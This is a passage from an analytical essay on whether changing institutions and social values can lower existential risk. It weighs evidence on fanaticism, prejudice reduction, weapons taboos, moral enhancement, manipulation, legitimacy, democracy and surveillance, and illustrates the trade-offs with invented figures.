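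Suppose they hate each other, and each counts half of the other's gains as a loss to itself. Each will then insist on at least 43, so only divisions that give each side between 43 and 57 will keep the peace. If each dislikes the other's gains as much as it likes its own, only an equal split will satisfy both. If they hate each other more than that, no division will.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by David Althaus and several co-authors, draws on Fearon's work to list five causes of war and argues that fanaticism makes four of them worse. Fanatics overestimate their chances of winning, and if both sides do so, their minimum demands may add up to more than there is to divide. Fanatics also refuse to compromise over some places or principles, and they tend to set up regimes whose leaders do not suffer in the wars they start. Other states believe fanatics' threats but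 not their promises, which makes agreements harder to reach. The essay finds no clear effect on the fifth cause, each side's uncertainty about the other's strength and resolve.

States can also fight without much hatred. A declining power may attack a rising one because it fears what its rival will do once stronger, and ordinary citizens' goodwill may not remove that fear. The essay itself attributes the First World War mainly to geopolitical competition. Democracies fight each other much less than other pairs of states do, but researchers disagree about why, so this pattern does not show that friendlier values prevent wars.

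Some of the best evidence that a campaign can reduce hostility for more than a few days comes from door-to-door canvassing in Miami. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported an experiment that randomly assigned 501 voters to talk with canvassers about either transgender people or recycling. The conversation about transgender people lasted about ten minutes, and canvassers asked voters to remember a time when somebody had judged them for being different. This conversation reduced prejudice by more than Americans' average prejudice against gay people had fallen between 1998 and 2012, and the difference was still there after three months. It also increased support for a law against discrimination, even after voters had seen arguments against the law.

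The new experiment mattered because the journal *Science* had retracted an earlier study of similar canvassing in 2015, after Broockman, Kalla and Peter Aronow found irregularities in its data. Kalla and Broockman's *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2020) reports three more experiments, some about immigrants. The effects were smaller but lasted at least four months. They depended on canvassers and voters exchanging stories without judging each other, and a shorter conversation that relied on arguments had no detectable effect.

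### From a changed attitude to a changed risk

Three or four months is long for the effect of one conversation, but short compared with the decades over which Daniel wants to reduce the risk of war. The experiments also concerned domestic minorities rather than a rival state, and the participants were voters rather than the people who decide whether to fight.

An invented example shows that changing many people's attitudes may lower existential risk only slightly. Suppose a campaign pays for 10 million conversations about a rival nuclear power, at $10 each, and one voter in twenty becomes less hostile as a result. Half of these return to their old opinion before the next election, which leaves 250,000 who vote differently. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that their votes change who wins. If they do, there is a 1 in 200 chance that the new winner avoids a war the other candidate would have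 fought, and a 1 in 100 chance that this war would have caused an existential catastrophe. The campaign has then lowered existential risk by one in a million for $100 million. At that rate, lowering it by 0.01 percentage points would cost $10 billion, ten times Todd's estimate for extinction risk.

The calculation may be too pessimistic. Politicians watch public opinion between elections, and people who change their minds may influence their friends. A less hostile public could also make peace negotiations easier for whichever candidate wins. But even if these effects made the campaign ten times as effective, the result would only match Todd's figure. The effects could also work against the campaign, because promoting friendship with an unpopular rival may provoke a louder opposing campaign.

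### Norms against particular weapons

A norm against a weapon can make its use less likely by influencing the people who plan and fight wars. If using a weapon would disgrace a country, its generals may leave it out of their plans and scientists may refuse to develop it. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that such a norm helps explain why no government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

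Fear of retaliation may explain some of the restraint in using nuclear weapons, but the United States also did not use them against North Vietnam, which had none. North Vietnam did have nuclear-armed allies, however, and American planners doubted that the bombs would be very useful against forces scattered through jungle. There is also evidence that officials felt constrained by the taboo against using nuclear weapons. In 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained about the taboo and wanted to get rid of it, which suggests that it made a difference. Still, it is hard to say how much of the restraint was moral.

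It is also unclear how many people share the norm against using nuclear weapons. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would save 20,000 American soldiers. A majority approved of the strike even when it would kill two million civilians. If officials are more reluctant than the public, the norm could weaken quickly under a leader who ignored them and followed public opinion.

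A norm against biological weapons may matter more for preventing extinction, since a virus can spread far beyond its intended victims. Such a norm did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly building these weapons while publicly condemning them, and the stigma gave the government another reason to hide its programme. Syria broke the older norm against chemical weapons in 2013, when its forces killed hundreds of people with sarin. International pressure then led it to surrender its declared stockpile, but it used chemical weapons again in later years. A norm that restrains most governments most of the time can save many lives, but it may have to restrain all of them all of the time to prevent extinction.

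### Cruel and fanatical people in power

Norms work least well on leaders who feel no shame. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) focus on people who score very high on narcissism, psychopathy, sadism or Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). They suspect that such people are more common among leaders than in the general population, because they badly want power and some of these traits help them get it. Such a leader might gamble recklessly during a nuclear crisis, refuse a peaceful settlement or, with sufficiently advanced technology, make their rule permanent.

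Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had several of these traits, and all were responsible for millions of deaths. Althaus and Baumann also cite a study in which American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. But they call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader dangers, such as great-power war and the breakdown of public institutions, "fairly weak". Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm than in those who did good, and political instability or extreme ideology might explain much of the harm.

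A change in values could help if it made voters and parties less willing to support cruel candidates, but they would first have to recognise such candidates. Althaus and Baumann point out that the most dangerous people are often good at hiding their traits, and that many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless. Voters who valued kindness might elect whichever candidate was best at faking it. Althaus and Baumann therefore want researchers to develop personality measures that are hard to cheat. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* suggests that working on the problem could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that there are fewer known high-impact opportunities than in its top priority areas.

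A leader can also do enormous harm out of sincere conviction. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. The paper classifies 116 events since 1800 in each of which intentional mass violence killed more than 100,000 people. According to the paper, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst, and fanatical actors were responsible for 69 per cent of all the deaths. The paper also estimates very roughly, mostly from surveys about support for violence, that between 500 million and a billion people now hold fanatical views.

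*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* relies on its authors' own classifications and admits that many are debatable. A reader might also object that it found so much fanaticism because it counted only intentional killing. The authors fairly reply, in the EA Forum discussion, that people also kill intentionally for territory, money or power, so the result was not guaranteed. But none of these atrocities was an existential catastrophe, and the causes of the worst events so far need not be the most likely causes of extinction. A list of intentional killings would leave out, for example, a laboratory accident in a well-meaning country.

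The essay's main proposal for changing values is to promote classical liberalism, which it defines as reliance on evidence, equal concern for all people, and limits on power. Each of these opposes a part of fanaticism. The essay rates none of its social or political proposals as exceptionally promising, and rates measures to keep advanced AI out of fanatics' hands more highly. As an example of how fast values can change for the worse, it notes that the Nazis and Communists in Germany together won 13 per cent of the vote in 1928 and 56 per cent in 1933. A campaign for tolerance that worked slowly in good times might not survive an economic collapse.

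### Moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think that education and persuasion are unlikely to be enough. In an article of 2008 and in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that humanity should look for biomedical ways to make people more moral. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Technology lets ever smaller groups do ever greater harm. Before long, a few people may be able to cause "ultimate harm", which would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever.
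2. Human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about those close to them and about the near future. They feel little more for a million victims than for a few, and less responsible for harm they allow than for harm they cause.
3. With this psychology, most people will not make the sacrifices that safety requires, and a few will be willing to use the most destructive weapons. Democracy does not solve the problem, because politicians who ask for large sacrifices lose votes.
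4. Traditional moral education works slowly, while technology advances quickly. Making people more intelligent, without making them more moral, would bring the danger closer.
5. Altruism and the sense of justice have a partly biological basis, so drugs or genetic changes could in principle strengthen them.

They conclude that researchers should try to develop such treatments, for use alongside education if they prove safe and effective.

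Some of the premises are weaker than others. Hanson's doubts about whether small groups are becoming more destructive apply to the first. The third may overstate the role of psychology, because even people who want to make a sacrifice may be unwilling to do so alone. In the experiment with the shared pool, a binding vote solved that problem without changing anyone's character. The fifth is true as a statement about what might be possible, but the existing evidence is discouraging. Persson and Savulescu discuss oxytocin, a hormone that seemed in some experiments to make people more trusting. Other experiments suggested that it mainly makes people favour their own group, which could make wars more likely, and later researchers have questioned many of the findings.

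#### Harris's objection from freedom

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), the philosopher John Harris objects that a treatment that made people unable to do wrong would take away something essential to morality, which is that they are "free to fall", as God says of human beings in Milton's *Paradise Lost*. If someone refrains from murder only because a drug stops her from wanting to kill, she has not chosen to do right. Harris also thinks that feelings such as aggression can be useful, for example when resisting an attacker. He would rather improve people's reasoning and knowledge, so that they can work out what is right and decide whether to do it.

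Persson and Savulescu reply that a treatment that strengthened sympathy would not turn people into machines. Some people are already so kind that they could not bring themselves to torture anyone, and nobody thinks this makes them less free than a sadist. An enhanced person would likewise still act for reasons. Persson and Savulescu also imagine a "God Machine" that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes a person's mind only when he is about to do something terrible, such as commit murder. They concede that the machine would take away the freedom to do terrible things, but they think the lives saved would be worth the loss.

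Their first reply is convincing against the general claim that moral enhancement destroys freedom. It does not help with a treatment that worked like the God Machine, and there they have to argue that safety matters more. Many people would accept that for murder but would not trust a government to decide what else the machine should prevent. (Whether anyone may change people's values without their consent is a separate moral question.)

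#### Too late, or too few people

Even a harmless treatment might arrive too late to prevent the use of the dangerous weapons. No such treatment exists yet, and testing its effects on character over a lifetime would take decades. Persson and Savulescu accept this possibility and argue only that the research is worth doing alongside other measures, since the danger may last long enough for a treatment to help.

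The other practical objection is that the treatment would reach too few people. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 8,000 people in the world are willing and able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 55 per cent a year. If a treatment works on nine in ten of them, 800 remain and the chance falls to about 8 per cent a year, but over ten years that still adds up to about 55 per cent. If the treatment is voluntary, the people who want to destroy civilisation will probably refuse it.

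Persson and Savulescu have suggested that a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory, as education is. They also support more surveillance to stop terrorists. A treatment would help more with dangers that depend on what most people do, such as climate change, because it would not have to reach everyone to change an election. A morally better majority might also vote for tighter controls on the few who remained dangerous. But much of the protection would then come from the controls, so Daniel would have to compare the treatment with campaigning directly for those controls.

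Another difficulty is that unenhanced people would have to design the treatment and decide who received it. If people are too selfish and short-sighted to handle dangerous technology, they may mishandle this treatment for the same reasons. A government could, for example, call obedience a virtue and use the treatment to strengthen it.

### A stronger sense of moral mission

Greater moral motivation can also be dangerous. Suppose a movement persuades half a country that it has a sacred duty to protect humanity's future. The movement's supporters pay higher taxes for laboratory safety and vote for an international body to inspect laboratories. They also start to see a rival state that refuses inspection as the enemy of all future generations. A compromise that would leave a few of that state's laboratories uninspected now seems to them like a betrayal of billions of people, and some of the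 movement's leaders begin to talk about bombing the laboratories.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 2 per cent from accidents and 1 per cent from war, and that the movement cuts the risk from accidents by a fifth, or 0.4 percentage points. If it also raised the risk from war by 40 per cent, the benefit would be cancelled, and any larger increase would raise the total risk. If the risks were instead 1 per cent from accidents and 2 per cent from war, an increase of only 10 per cent in the risk from war would cancel the benefit.

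There are grounds for the worry. Russell wanted to save humanity from nuclear war, and this led him to recommend threatening the Soviet Union with one. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites research by Linda Skitka and colleagues, who found that people with stronger moral convictions were less tolerant of those who disagreed and less cooperative with them. In the discussion of that paper, one reader warned that longtermism could produce its own fanatics, because someone certain that an almost infinite good is at stake may conclude that it justifies any means. The authors shared this concern and noted that effective altruism, the movement from which much longtermism comes, might run the same risk.

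Another reader, an Indonesian sociologist, pointed out that even a movement for freedom can lead to mass murder. Between 500,000 and a million people died in Indonesia's anti-communist killings of 1965 and 1966, which Western governments encouraged in the name of defending liberal democracy. The reply was that fanatical anti-communism caused the killings, and that the governments had betrayed liberal principles. This may be true, but if Daniel promotes a value because it should make people more careful, he still has to consider what its supporters are likely to do in practice, including those who misunderstand it.

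Strong conviction does not always have this effect. The essay's counterexample is Martin Luther King, who was deeply committed to his cause but remained open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines, and rejected violence. Perhaps the movement could teach the same restraint along with its concern for the future. But its founders will not control which part of the message spreads. "Future generations are in danger" is a simpler slogan than a warning against overconfidence, and a frightened public may remember only the slogan.

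A campaigner could check for the harmful effect while the movement was still small by asking members about compromise and the use of force as well as future generations. If members became more concerned about the future but less willing to compromise, she would have reason to change the message before it reached people who command armies.

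## Limits on promoting institutions and values as means

If a campaign's message turns out to make people more warlike, the campaigner can change it. But some institutions and values do good only while people care about them for reasons other than their usefulness, so they may stop working if everyone treats them purely as a means. Others would work, but would be wrong to use because they would restrict people's freedom or reduce their say in how they are governed.

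### Effects that disappear when people aim at them

In *States That Are Essentially By-Products*, Jon Elster (1983) discusses states that can come about only as a side effect of doing something for another purpose, because trying to produce them prevents them. One of his examples is spontaneity, since a person who plans to be spontaneous is not acting spontaneously. Similarly, someone who tries hard to fall asleep usually stays awake. Because some of these states are useful, people are tempted to aim at them, which Elster calls a fallacy.

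In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) applies the idea to politics. Many writers have praised political participation for educating the people who take part. In a passage reprinted in Dissent's *We, the Jury…*, Alexis de Tocqueville called the American jury a free school. He did not know whether it helped the litigants, but was sure that it was good for the jurors. Elster accepts that participation can have such benefits, but argues that they cannot be its main purpose because people gain them only by working seriously at something else.

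Elster's example is an interview with the historian E. P. Thompson, who was about to join a rally in Trafalgar Square. Asked whether the rally would have any impact, Thompson said that wasn't really the point, because it showed that democracy was alive and gave people self-respect. He added that Chartism, the nineteenth-century British campaign for a charter of political rights, had been good for the Chartists although they never got their charter. Elster replies that the Chartists would not have said so. They thought they might win, and they gained self-respect because they took the struggle seriously.

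Elster says that the founders of an institution may secretly hope it will improve the characters of those who take part, but cannot coherently defend their proposal in public by appealing to these effects. Tocqueville avoided this mistake because he was assessing from a distance a system that already existed. In a footnote to *Publicity and Secrecy in Jury Proceedings*, Elster suggests that jurors might try less hard if they heard that the main reason for using them was to build their characters.

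"Cannot" is too strong, since present-day defenders of the jury openly argue that it teaches people to be citizens, according to *Democracy's "Free School"*. This argument isn't contradictory, because the jurors still have a case to decide. Some evidence also suggests that the benefit is real. Carole Pateman and Jane Mansbridge, two leading theorists of participation, doubted that anyone could test for it, according to *The Jury Expert*, but John Gastil and colleagues later did so by matching court records with voting records. In *The Jury and Democracy* (2010), they reported that people who had seldom voted did so more often after deliberating on a criminal jury. This fits Elster's account, since those jurors had a defendant's future to think about.

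### An assembly set up only to lower risk

Suppose Daniel proposes a citizens' assembly only because it would lower existential risk. If its members will decide which laboratories may handle dangerous viruses, Elster's argument does not count against his proposal, because the members are themselves working to lower risk and can all know that the assembly exists for this purpose. Elster thinks politics should be instrumental in this sense, because real decisions make political debate urgent.

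But Daniel might expect the assembly to help by changing its members. Perhaps people who have argued with their opponents for a year become more patient and less willing to follow a reckless leader. He does not care what they recommend, and ministers have privately agreed to thank them and ignore their recommendations. If the members find out, they will have little reason to study the evidence or persuade anyone, so they will not develop the patience he expected.

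Daniel could avoid this by giving the assembly something real to decide, but then he has to accept its decisions, even if it licenses an experiment he thinks far too dangerous. Elster doubts that discussion reliably makes people wiser, since members of a group can reinforce each other's biases or drift towards whatever the majority seems to think. He would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had opposed it than if it were unanimous. Daniel therefore has to include the assembly's possible mistakes when he estimates its effect on risk.

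Changing social values involves a similar difficulty. People cannot believe that foreigners' lives matter just because the belief would make war less likely, any more than they can believe it is raining because somebody will pay them to. They need a reason about the foreigners themselves. A campaign that mentioned only the danger of war might persuade people to act as if they cared, but they would probably stop once the danger seemed to have passed.

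### Designers and participants with different reasons

Daniel could reply that his reason for creating the assembly need not be the members' reason for working hard in it. The organiser of a chess tournament may want to keep teenagers out of trouble, while the teenagers want to win. They can know why she organised it and still play seriously. Similarly, Daniel could tell the members both that he hopes the work will make them more patient and that parliament will act on what they decide.

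The reply is less comfortable if the assembly works only while its members do not know his reason. Parfit discusses a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He calls a theory self-effacing if, by the theory's own standard, people ought to stop believing it. For example, people who always try to produce the best outcome might become so cold and calculating that they produce worse outcomes than people who love their families and keep their promises. Anyone who wanted the best outcome would then have reason to hope that people, including herself, stopped thinking in terms of outcomes.

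Parfit argues that a theory can be true even if believing it has bad effects. He imagines that Satan knows which theory is best and makes believing it harmful. Likewise, the assembly could lower risk even if it would collapse once its members learned that it existed for this purpose.

Whether Daniel may hide that reason is a separate question. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), thought that a utilitarian might sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. He added that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly quiet. Bernard Williams called such views "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He had in mind an elite that calculates consequences and finds it useful for everyone else to believe in and follow simpler rules.

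The moral objection is that people who live under an institution are entitled to know the reasons for it, because they cannot challenge reasons they haven't been told. John Rawls made this part of his theory of justice by requiring that the principles behind a society's basic institutions be public. A designer who keeps his reasons secret also loses the help of critics. If Daniel has overestimated how much the assembly lowers risk, critics who don't know his reasoning cannot point out the mistake.

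Daniel's purpose may also come out. If the chance of this is 5 per cent each year (an invented figure), the chance that it stays hidden for twenty years is about 36 per cent. Exposure may leave matters worse than if he had done nothing. The CIA used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover while it looked for Osama bin Laden. When newspapers revealed this in 2011, parents stopped trusting the vaccinators. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann, in *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022), found that vaccination then fell, and fell more in districts where Islamist parties had stronger support.

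Some secrecy is compatible with publicity. A parliament can openly pass a law that allows unannounced inspections of laboratories, or that lets a commissioner withhold the recipe for a virus. Citizens don't know the inspection dates or the recipe, but they know that officials are keeping these secrets and why, and they can vote to change the law. Daniel doesn't have to volunteer every motive either. He may let Ruth make the speech for the bill because her argument will win more votes than his. But if a colleague asks for his reasons, he should give them, and if the assembly can survive only as long as he lies about it, he should look for another way to lower the risk.

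### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Robert Noggle argues in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that a manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator herself thinks inappropriate. This account allows a campaigner to appeal to emotion. She is not manipulating voters if she shows them photographs of Hiroshima because she thinks horror is the right response to nuclear war, but she would be if she used the photographs to win support for an unrelated tax. The canvassers in Miami did not rely on arguments either, but they asked voters to remember being judged for being different, a memory relevant to how the voters should treat other people.

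Daniel would fail Noggle's test if he defended the commissioner by telling voters, as though he were convinced, that the unborn have a right to be heard. He is agnostic about that, so he would be trying to make voters more confident than he thinks they should be. He could honestly say that many people find the argument persuasive, explain it, and let voters judge it for themselves.

The account does not seem to cover every case. Suppose a campaigner sincerely believes that people should care more about future generations, and aims her advertisements at the recently bereaved because grief makes them easier to persuade. She wants them to have an attitude she considers correct, but her method would work just as well for a false belief. This seems manipulative too. A better test would consider how she changes their minds as well as what she wants them to think.

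Giving people a drug secretly would bypass their judgment altogether. In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019), Parker Crutchfield argues that if a government is going to make moral enhancement compulsory, it should do so without telling people, because a secret programme would respect liberty and autonomy better than an open one. A secret programme would not have to force anyone to go to a clinic. But people who knew about the programme could at least vote against it, and might notice if officials began to strengthen obedience as well as kindness. They could do neither if it were secret, so a secret programme seems worse for both liberty and autonomy.

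Elster sees a dilemma for reformers. Methods that are unlike the goal may corrupt it, but people who behave as if they already lived in a good society may never reach one. He suspects it might take eloquence or even propaganda to create a society in which people settle things by rational discussion. For someone trying to reduce existential risk, corrupting the goal is probably the greater danger, because that work depends on citizens who will question a false alarm or a reckless minister, and propaganda trains people not to question.

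### The stakes-sensitivity argument

Even an honest campaign can be for something that wrongs people. Some longtermists argue that this matters much less when the far future is at stake. Barrett and Schmidt adapt an argument by Greaves and MacAskill to institutions, and it runs roughly as follows:

- **Premise A.** When very much is at stake in how good the outcome will be, consequences largely outweigh other moral considerations, such as rights and fair procedures, in determining which institutions to choose.
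- **Premise B.** Very much is at stake when we choose among institutions that would significantly affect the far future in expectation.
- **Conclusion C.** Consequences therefore largely determine which of those institutions to choose.

Barrett and Schmidt set out this argument without endorsing it. It goes further than the original, which concerned decisions that face no serious moral constraints, such as where to give money. Their 2022 version went further still, because it lacked the word "largely" in the first part of premise A and its premise B covered institutions that affect the far future at all, which could include almost any institution.

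Emergencies make premise A plausible. Most people think a government may requisition houses during a flood but not in an ordinary week. In most emergencies, however, identifiable people will probably die unless somebody acts, whereas efforts to protect the far future often make only a tiny change in the probability of an enormous loss. Suppose killing an innocent person would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With 10<sup>14</sup> future lives at stake, this would save 100,000 lives in expectation. Many people who would reluctantly kill one person to save a city of 100,000 for certain would refuse to do it for the one-in-a-billion chance. If they are right, a high expected value is not enough to make premise A apply.

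The premise also needs a condition about alternatives. A government may requisition houses in a flood if people have nowhere else to go, but not if there are empty hotels nearby. Only the extra good a rights violation does, compared with the best option that violates nobody's rights, could justify it. That extra good may be small even when the total stakes are huge.

Emergencies are also temporary, but if the far future is always at stake, other moral considerations would always be largely outweighed. A defender could accept this and argue that we live in an unusually dangerous time. She would then need evidence that the danger is temporary and a way to restore people's rights when it ends.

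Some moral views reject premise B. On a "person-affecting" view, it is neither good nor bad to create happy people, so the lives that extinction would prevent do not add to the value of avoiding it. On a "non-aggregative" view, we should care more about a large harm to one person than about any number of smaller harms to others. If a policy gives each future person only a tiny chance of a benefit, a non-aggregationist may treat each chance as a small claim and refuse to add the claims up. Premise B could also fail to apply for empirical reasons, if the institution's effects fade over time or are impossible to predict.

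These replies to premise B protect rights less than they seem to. Near-term extinction would kill about eight billion people alive now, all of whom matter on a person-affecting view. So the stakes of a policy that clearly and substantially lowered the risk would be very high on most moral views.

The conclusion is also less permissive than it may sound, because an institution's consequences include its abuses. Someone who accepts the whole argument still has to count the chance that an emergency power will lead to permanent tyranny.

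### Freedom

Barrett and Schmidt examine several political values and find that each seems to conflict with longtermist aims but may also support them. Reformers would welcome this finding, since they could protect what they value without giving up any safety, so they should check it carefully. Elster notes that there are usually several ways to promote the common good, each of which gives some group an extra benefit. The group can then sincerely come to believe an economic theory on which only the arrangement that benefits it works. People who value both liberty and survival could be similarly tempted to believe that liberty always helps humanity survive.

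The conflict is clearest in Bostrom's proposal for policing a world in which anyone can build a weapon of mass destruction. How bad such policing would be depends partly on what freedom is. On most liberal accounts, people are free to the extent that they have options, and surveillance that deters only murder removes few valuable options. On republican accounts, people are unfree if others have uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if they never use it. A government could therefore make people less free by building a surveillance system, even if it never switched the system on. Libertarians tie freedom to each person's rights over her own body and property, and may object to the taxes that fund surveillance as well as to the surveillance itself.

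If freedom is a good to promote, Daniel can argue that some restrictions now would protect the freedom of many more people later. That comparison is irrelevant if freedom is something we must respect in each person. But even strict defenders of rights allow some exceptions. Libertarians let the police stop someone who is about to harm others, and Robert Nozick left open whether rights might be overridden to prevent "catastrophic moral horrors". The first exception covers stopping the person who is building the weapon, but it does not obviously cover watching the millions of innocent people officials would have to monitor to find him.

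Barrett and Schmidt also offer evidence that freedom is useful, since freer societies tend to be happier and most rich countries are liberal democracies. For Daniel's purpose these are only side benefits, because happiness and wealth are not safety from catastrophe. Their better arguments explain how freedom could reduce existential risk. A society in which people can criticise its values is less likely to lock in a mistake, and a strong commitment to freedom makes permanent tyranny harder to establish. But these arguments cover only the risk from lock-in and tyranny. They give no reason to think that freedom lowers the risk from laboratories, where letting researchers do as they like could increase it.

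### Legitimacy

A government is legitimate if it has the right to rule, which means at least that it may permissibly use its power. Philosophers have traced this right to the consent of the governed, to fair democratic procedures, or to laws that every reasonable citizen has reason to accept. On any of these accounts, a government could lack the right to impose a measure that would save humanity. Barrett and Schmidt think that longtermism conflicts more sharply with legitimacy than with freedom. One can restrict some freedom now for the sake of more freedom later, but it would be strange to say that a government may rule illegitimately today because this will make later governments more legitimate.

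Citizens may accept stronger measures than reformers fear. Extinction would kill them too, so measures against it might be justifiable to nearly everyone. Barrett and Schmidt cite a survey by Eric Martinez and Christoph Winter, in which most legal professionals and laypeople said the law should protect future people much more than it does. This is encouraging for Ruth's commissioner, but it is weaker support for intrusive measures, since someone can want better protection for future people and still object to inspectors in her kitchen.

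Ross Mittiga argues that high stakes can change what is legitimate. In an emergency such as the Covid-19 pandemic, governments can legitimately use powers that would be illegitimate in normal times, and he thinks climate change may be an emergency of this kind. If he is right, a government that uses such powers may have no wrong to make up for, whereas if the stakes only outweighed legitimacy, it would still wrong people and might owe them an apology or compensation. Barrett and Schmidt reply that most theorists think a government can lose its legitimacy by behaving very badly, but few think it can gain legitimacy just by doing enough good. They add that longtermists should be alarmed by a government that declares a permanent emergency, because tyranny can begin that way.

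Tyler John argues instead that governments need to be legitimate to future people as well. He reasons that present governments also subject later generations to whatever makes ruling need justification, such as coercion. Ludvig Beckman objects that present governments don't rule future people, who can repeal our laws. This seems right about ordinary statutes, but it doesn't apply to a lock-in. If the constitution that made tyranny impossible were permanent, future people could never remove other parts of it that they disliked. So the more durable Daniel makes a reform, the stronger future people's claim that he should have considered whether they could accept it.

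### Democracy

A majority may vote against a measure that would lower existential risk. If democracy matters for its own sake, because it treats citizens as equals or lets them govern themselves, then even people who are sure the result is mistaken have a reason to accept it. John Halstead argues that this reason has limits, because nearly every major theory of democracy implies that we should use whatever procedure gives better results when the moral stakes are very high. If the stakes are that high in every decision that significantly affects the far future, the value of democracy for its own sake would carry little weight in those decisions.

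Ruth would say that a vote among the living is not fully democratic. One principle is that everybody a decision affects should have some influence over it, and another is that everybody who has to obey it should. Either might give future people a claim to a voice. The first is hard to apply because our decisions also affect who will exist, and it is hard to say that a law harms people who would not have been born without it. Beckman's objection applies to the second. Even if Ruth is right, the commissioner can only guess what future people would say, and it would be risky to let her guess override the votes of people who can speak for themselves.

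Like the evidence about freedom, much of the evidence that democracy is useful does not measure existential risk. Democracies have better human rights records and may grow faster, but neither shows that they are less likely to suffer a catastrophe. Democracies also do much better on Roman Krznaric's index of how well countries look after later generations. Barrett and Schmidt, who cite the index, know of no other systematic attempt to measure this. It is more relevant than national income, but a correlation across countries does not show that democracy caused the higher scores, and looking after later generations is not the same as preventing a catastrophe. The evidence against authoritarian government is somewhat firmer. People who favour stronger central control to deal with climate change often admit that authoritarian governments have poor environmental records.

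Condorcet's result about groups whose members are usually wrong could favour leaving decisions about engineered viruses to experts. But if experts are not much better than other people at predicting the far future, relying on a varied group whose members make different mistakes may be safer. Barrett and Schmidt leave this open. The answer probably depends on the question, since virologists know more than voters about how a virus spreads, but have no special knowledge of how much privacy people should give up to stop it.

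### Who decides which risks justify which reforms

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, think that researchers on existential risk have too often answered such questions for everyone else. They argue that the field is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach" that combines strong longtermism, total utilitarianism and transhumanism, the view that it would be valuable to develop beings who live longer and richer lives than humans do. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists of any kind, and Cremer and Kemp expect that an even smaller share of the general public holds all three views. Yet the approach's supporters are concentrated around a few elite universities and the San Francisco Bay Area, receive money from billionaires, and have advised governments.

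Values matter for institutional reform because they affect which outcomes count as catastrophes. In his early work, Bostrom treats a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this standard puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Many people would find this absurd and would not accept a surveillance state to prevent such a future.

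Values also affect the choice of remedy. Cremer and Kemp observe that Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) ranks artificial intelligence as the largest risk this century and recommends research on making advanced systems safe, but could also have recommended delaying them or putting them under democratic control. They say that some people will find the surveillance Bostrom describes appealing and others will find it appalling. They call the danger that a remedy will do harm "response risk". To reduce it, they want researchers to study the chance of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good, and the public to deliberate democratically about which risks are worth taking.

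One reply to Cremer and Kemp is that an unusual view may be correct. They accept this, but argue that relying on a single unusual view is dangerous when so much is uncertain. A better reply is that much of the case for reducing extinction risk doesn't depend on the techno-utopian approach. Shulman and Thornley's argument relies only on the deaths of people now alive, and Coleman and colleagues found that ordinary people consider preventing extinction one of several important issues, though not the most important. But people who agree that extinction is worth preventing can still disagree about which sacrifices are acceptable, and this part of the criticism matters most for reform.

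Critics can also object that majorities overlook new dangers. If researchers had chosen which risks to study by vote, they might have studied only those that were already famous. This is a good reason to let researchers and philanthropists investigate unpopular ideas, but not to let them impose the remedies. Deliberation may also go wrong, and a vote among the living leaves out future people, for whom the decision may matter most.

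Doing nothing is not a neutral choice either. A laboratory that works on dangerous viruses imposes a risk on people in other countries who never agreed to it. It is fair to ask what authority the laboratory has to do this, if reformers need public authority to restrict it. This extends Cremer and Kemp's question to the people who create the risks, though it does not answer it. It would be reasonable for researchers to estimate the dangers and propose several remedies, including ones they dislike, and for accountable institutions to choose among them.

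### Mass surveillance against engineered pandemics

Suppose a government wants to record everyone's purchases, messages and movements so that software can find anyone building a deadly virus. Its only justification is that this would lower existential risk.

A camera works whatever people think it is for, so Elster's problem does not affect the recording itself. But protection against pandemics also depends on people admitting to accidents, reporting colleagues who frighten them, and going to a clinic when they feel ill. They do these things partly because they trust the officials who will hear about it. If the government set up a friendly helpline only to gather names, and callers found out, they would stop calling, much as parents in Pakistan stopped bringing their children for vaccination. The government would then learn less about what goes wrong in laboratories, even though it knew more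 about what people buy.

False alarms would make this worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that five people in a country of 50 million are building such a virus, and that the software identifies 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag four or five of the builders and about 50,000 innocent people, many of them probably biologists whose cooperation the government needs.

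The surveillance system should also be compared with less intrusive measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and licensing the laboratories that can use it. Suppose surveillance would cut the chance of extinction this century by 0.10 percentage points and these targeted checks would cut it by 0.08. If surveillance also raised the chance of a permanent tyranny by 0.03 points, it would lower existential risk by only 0.07 points. The targeted checks would then be better even for someone who fully accepted the stakes-sensitivity argument and cared only about existential risk.

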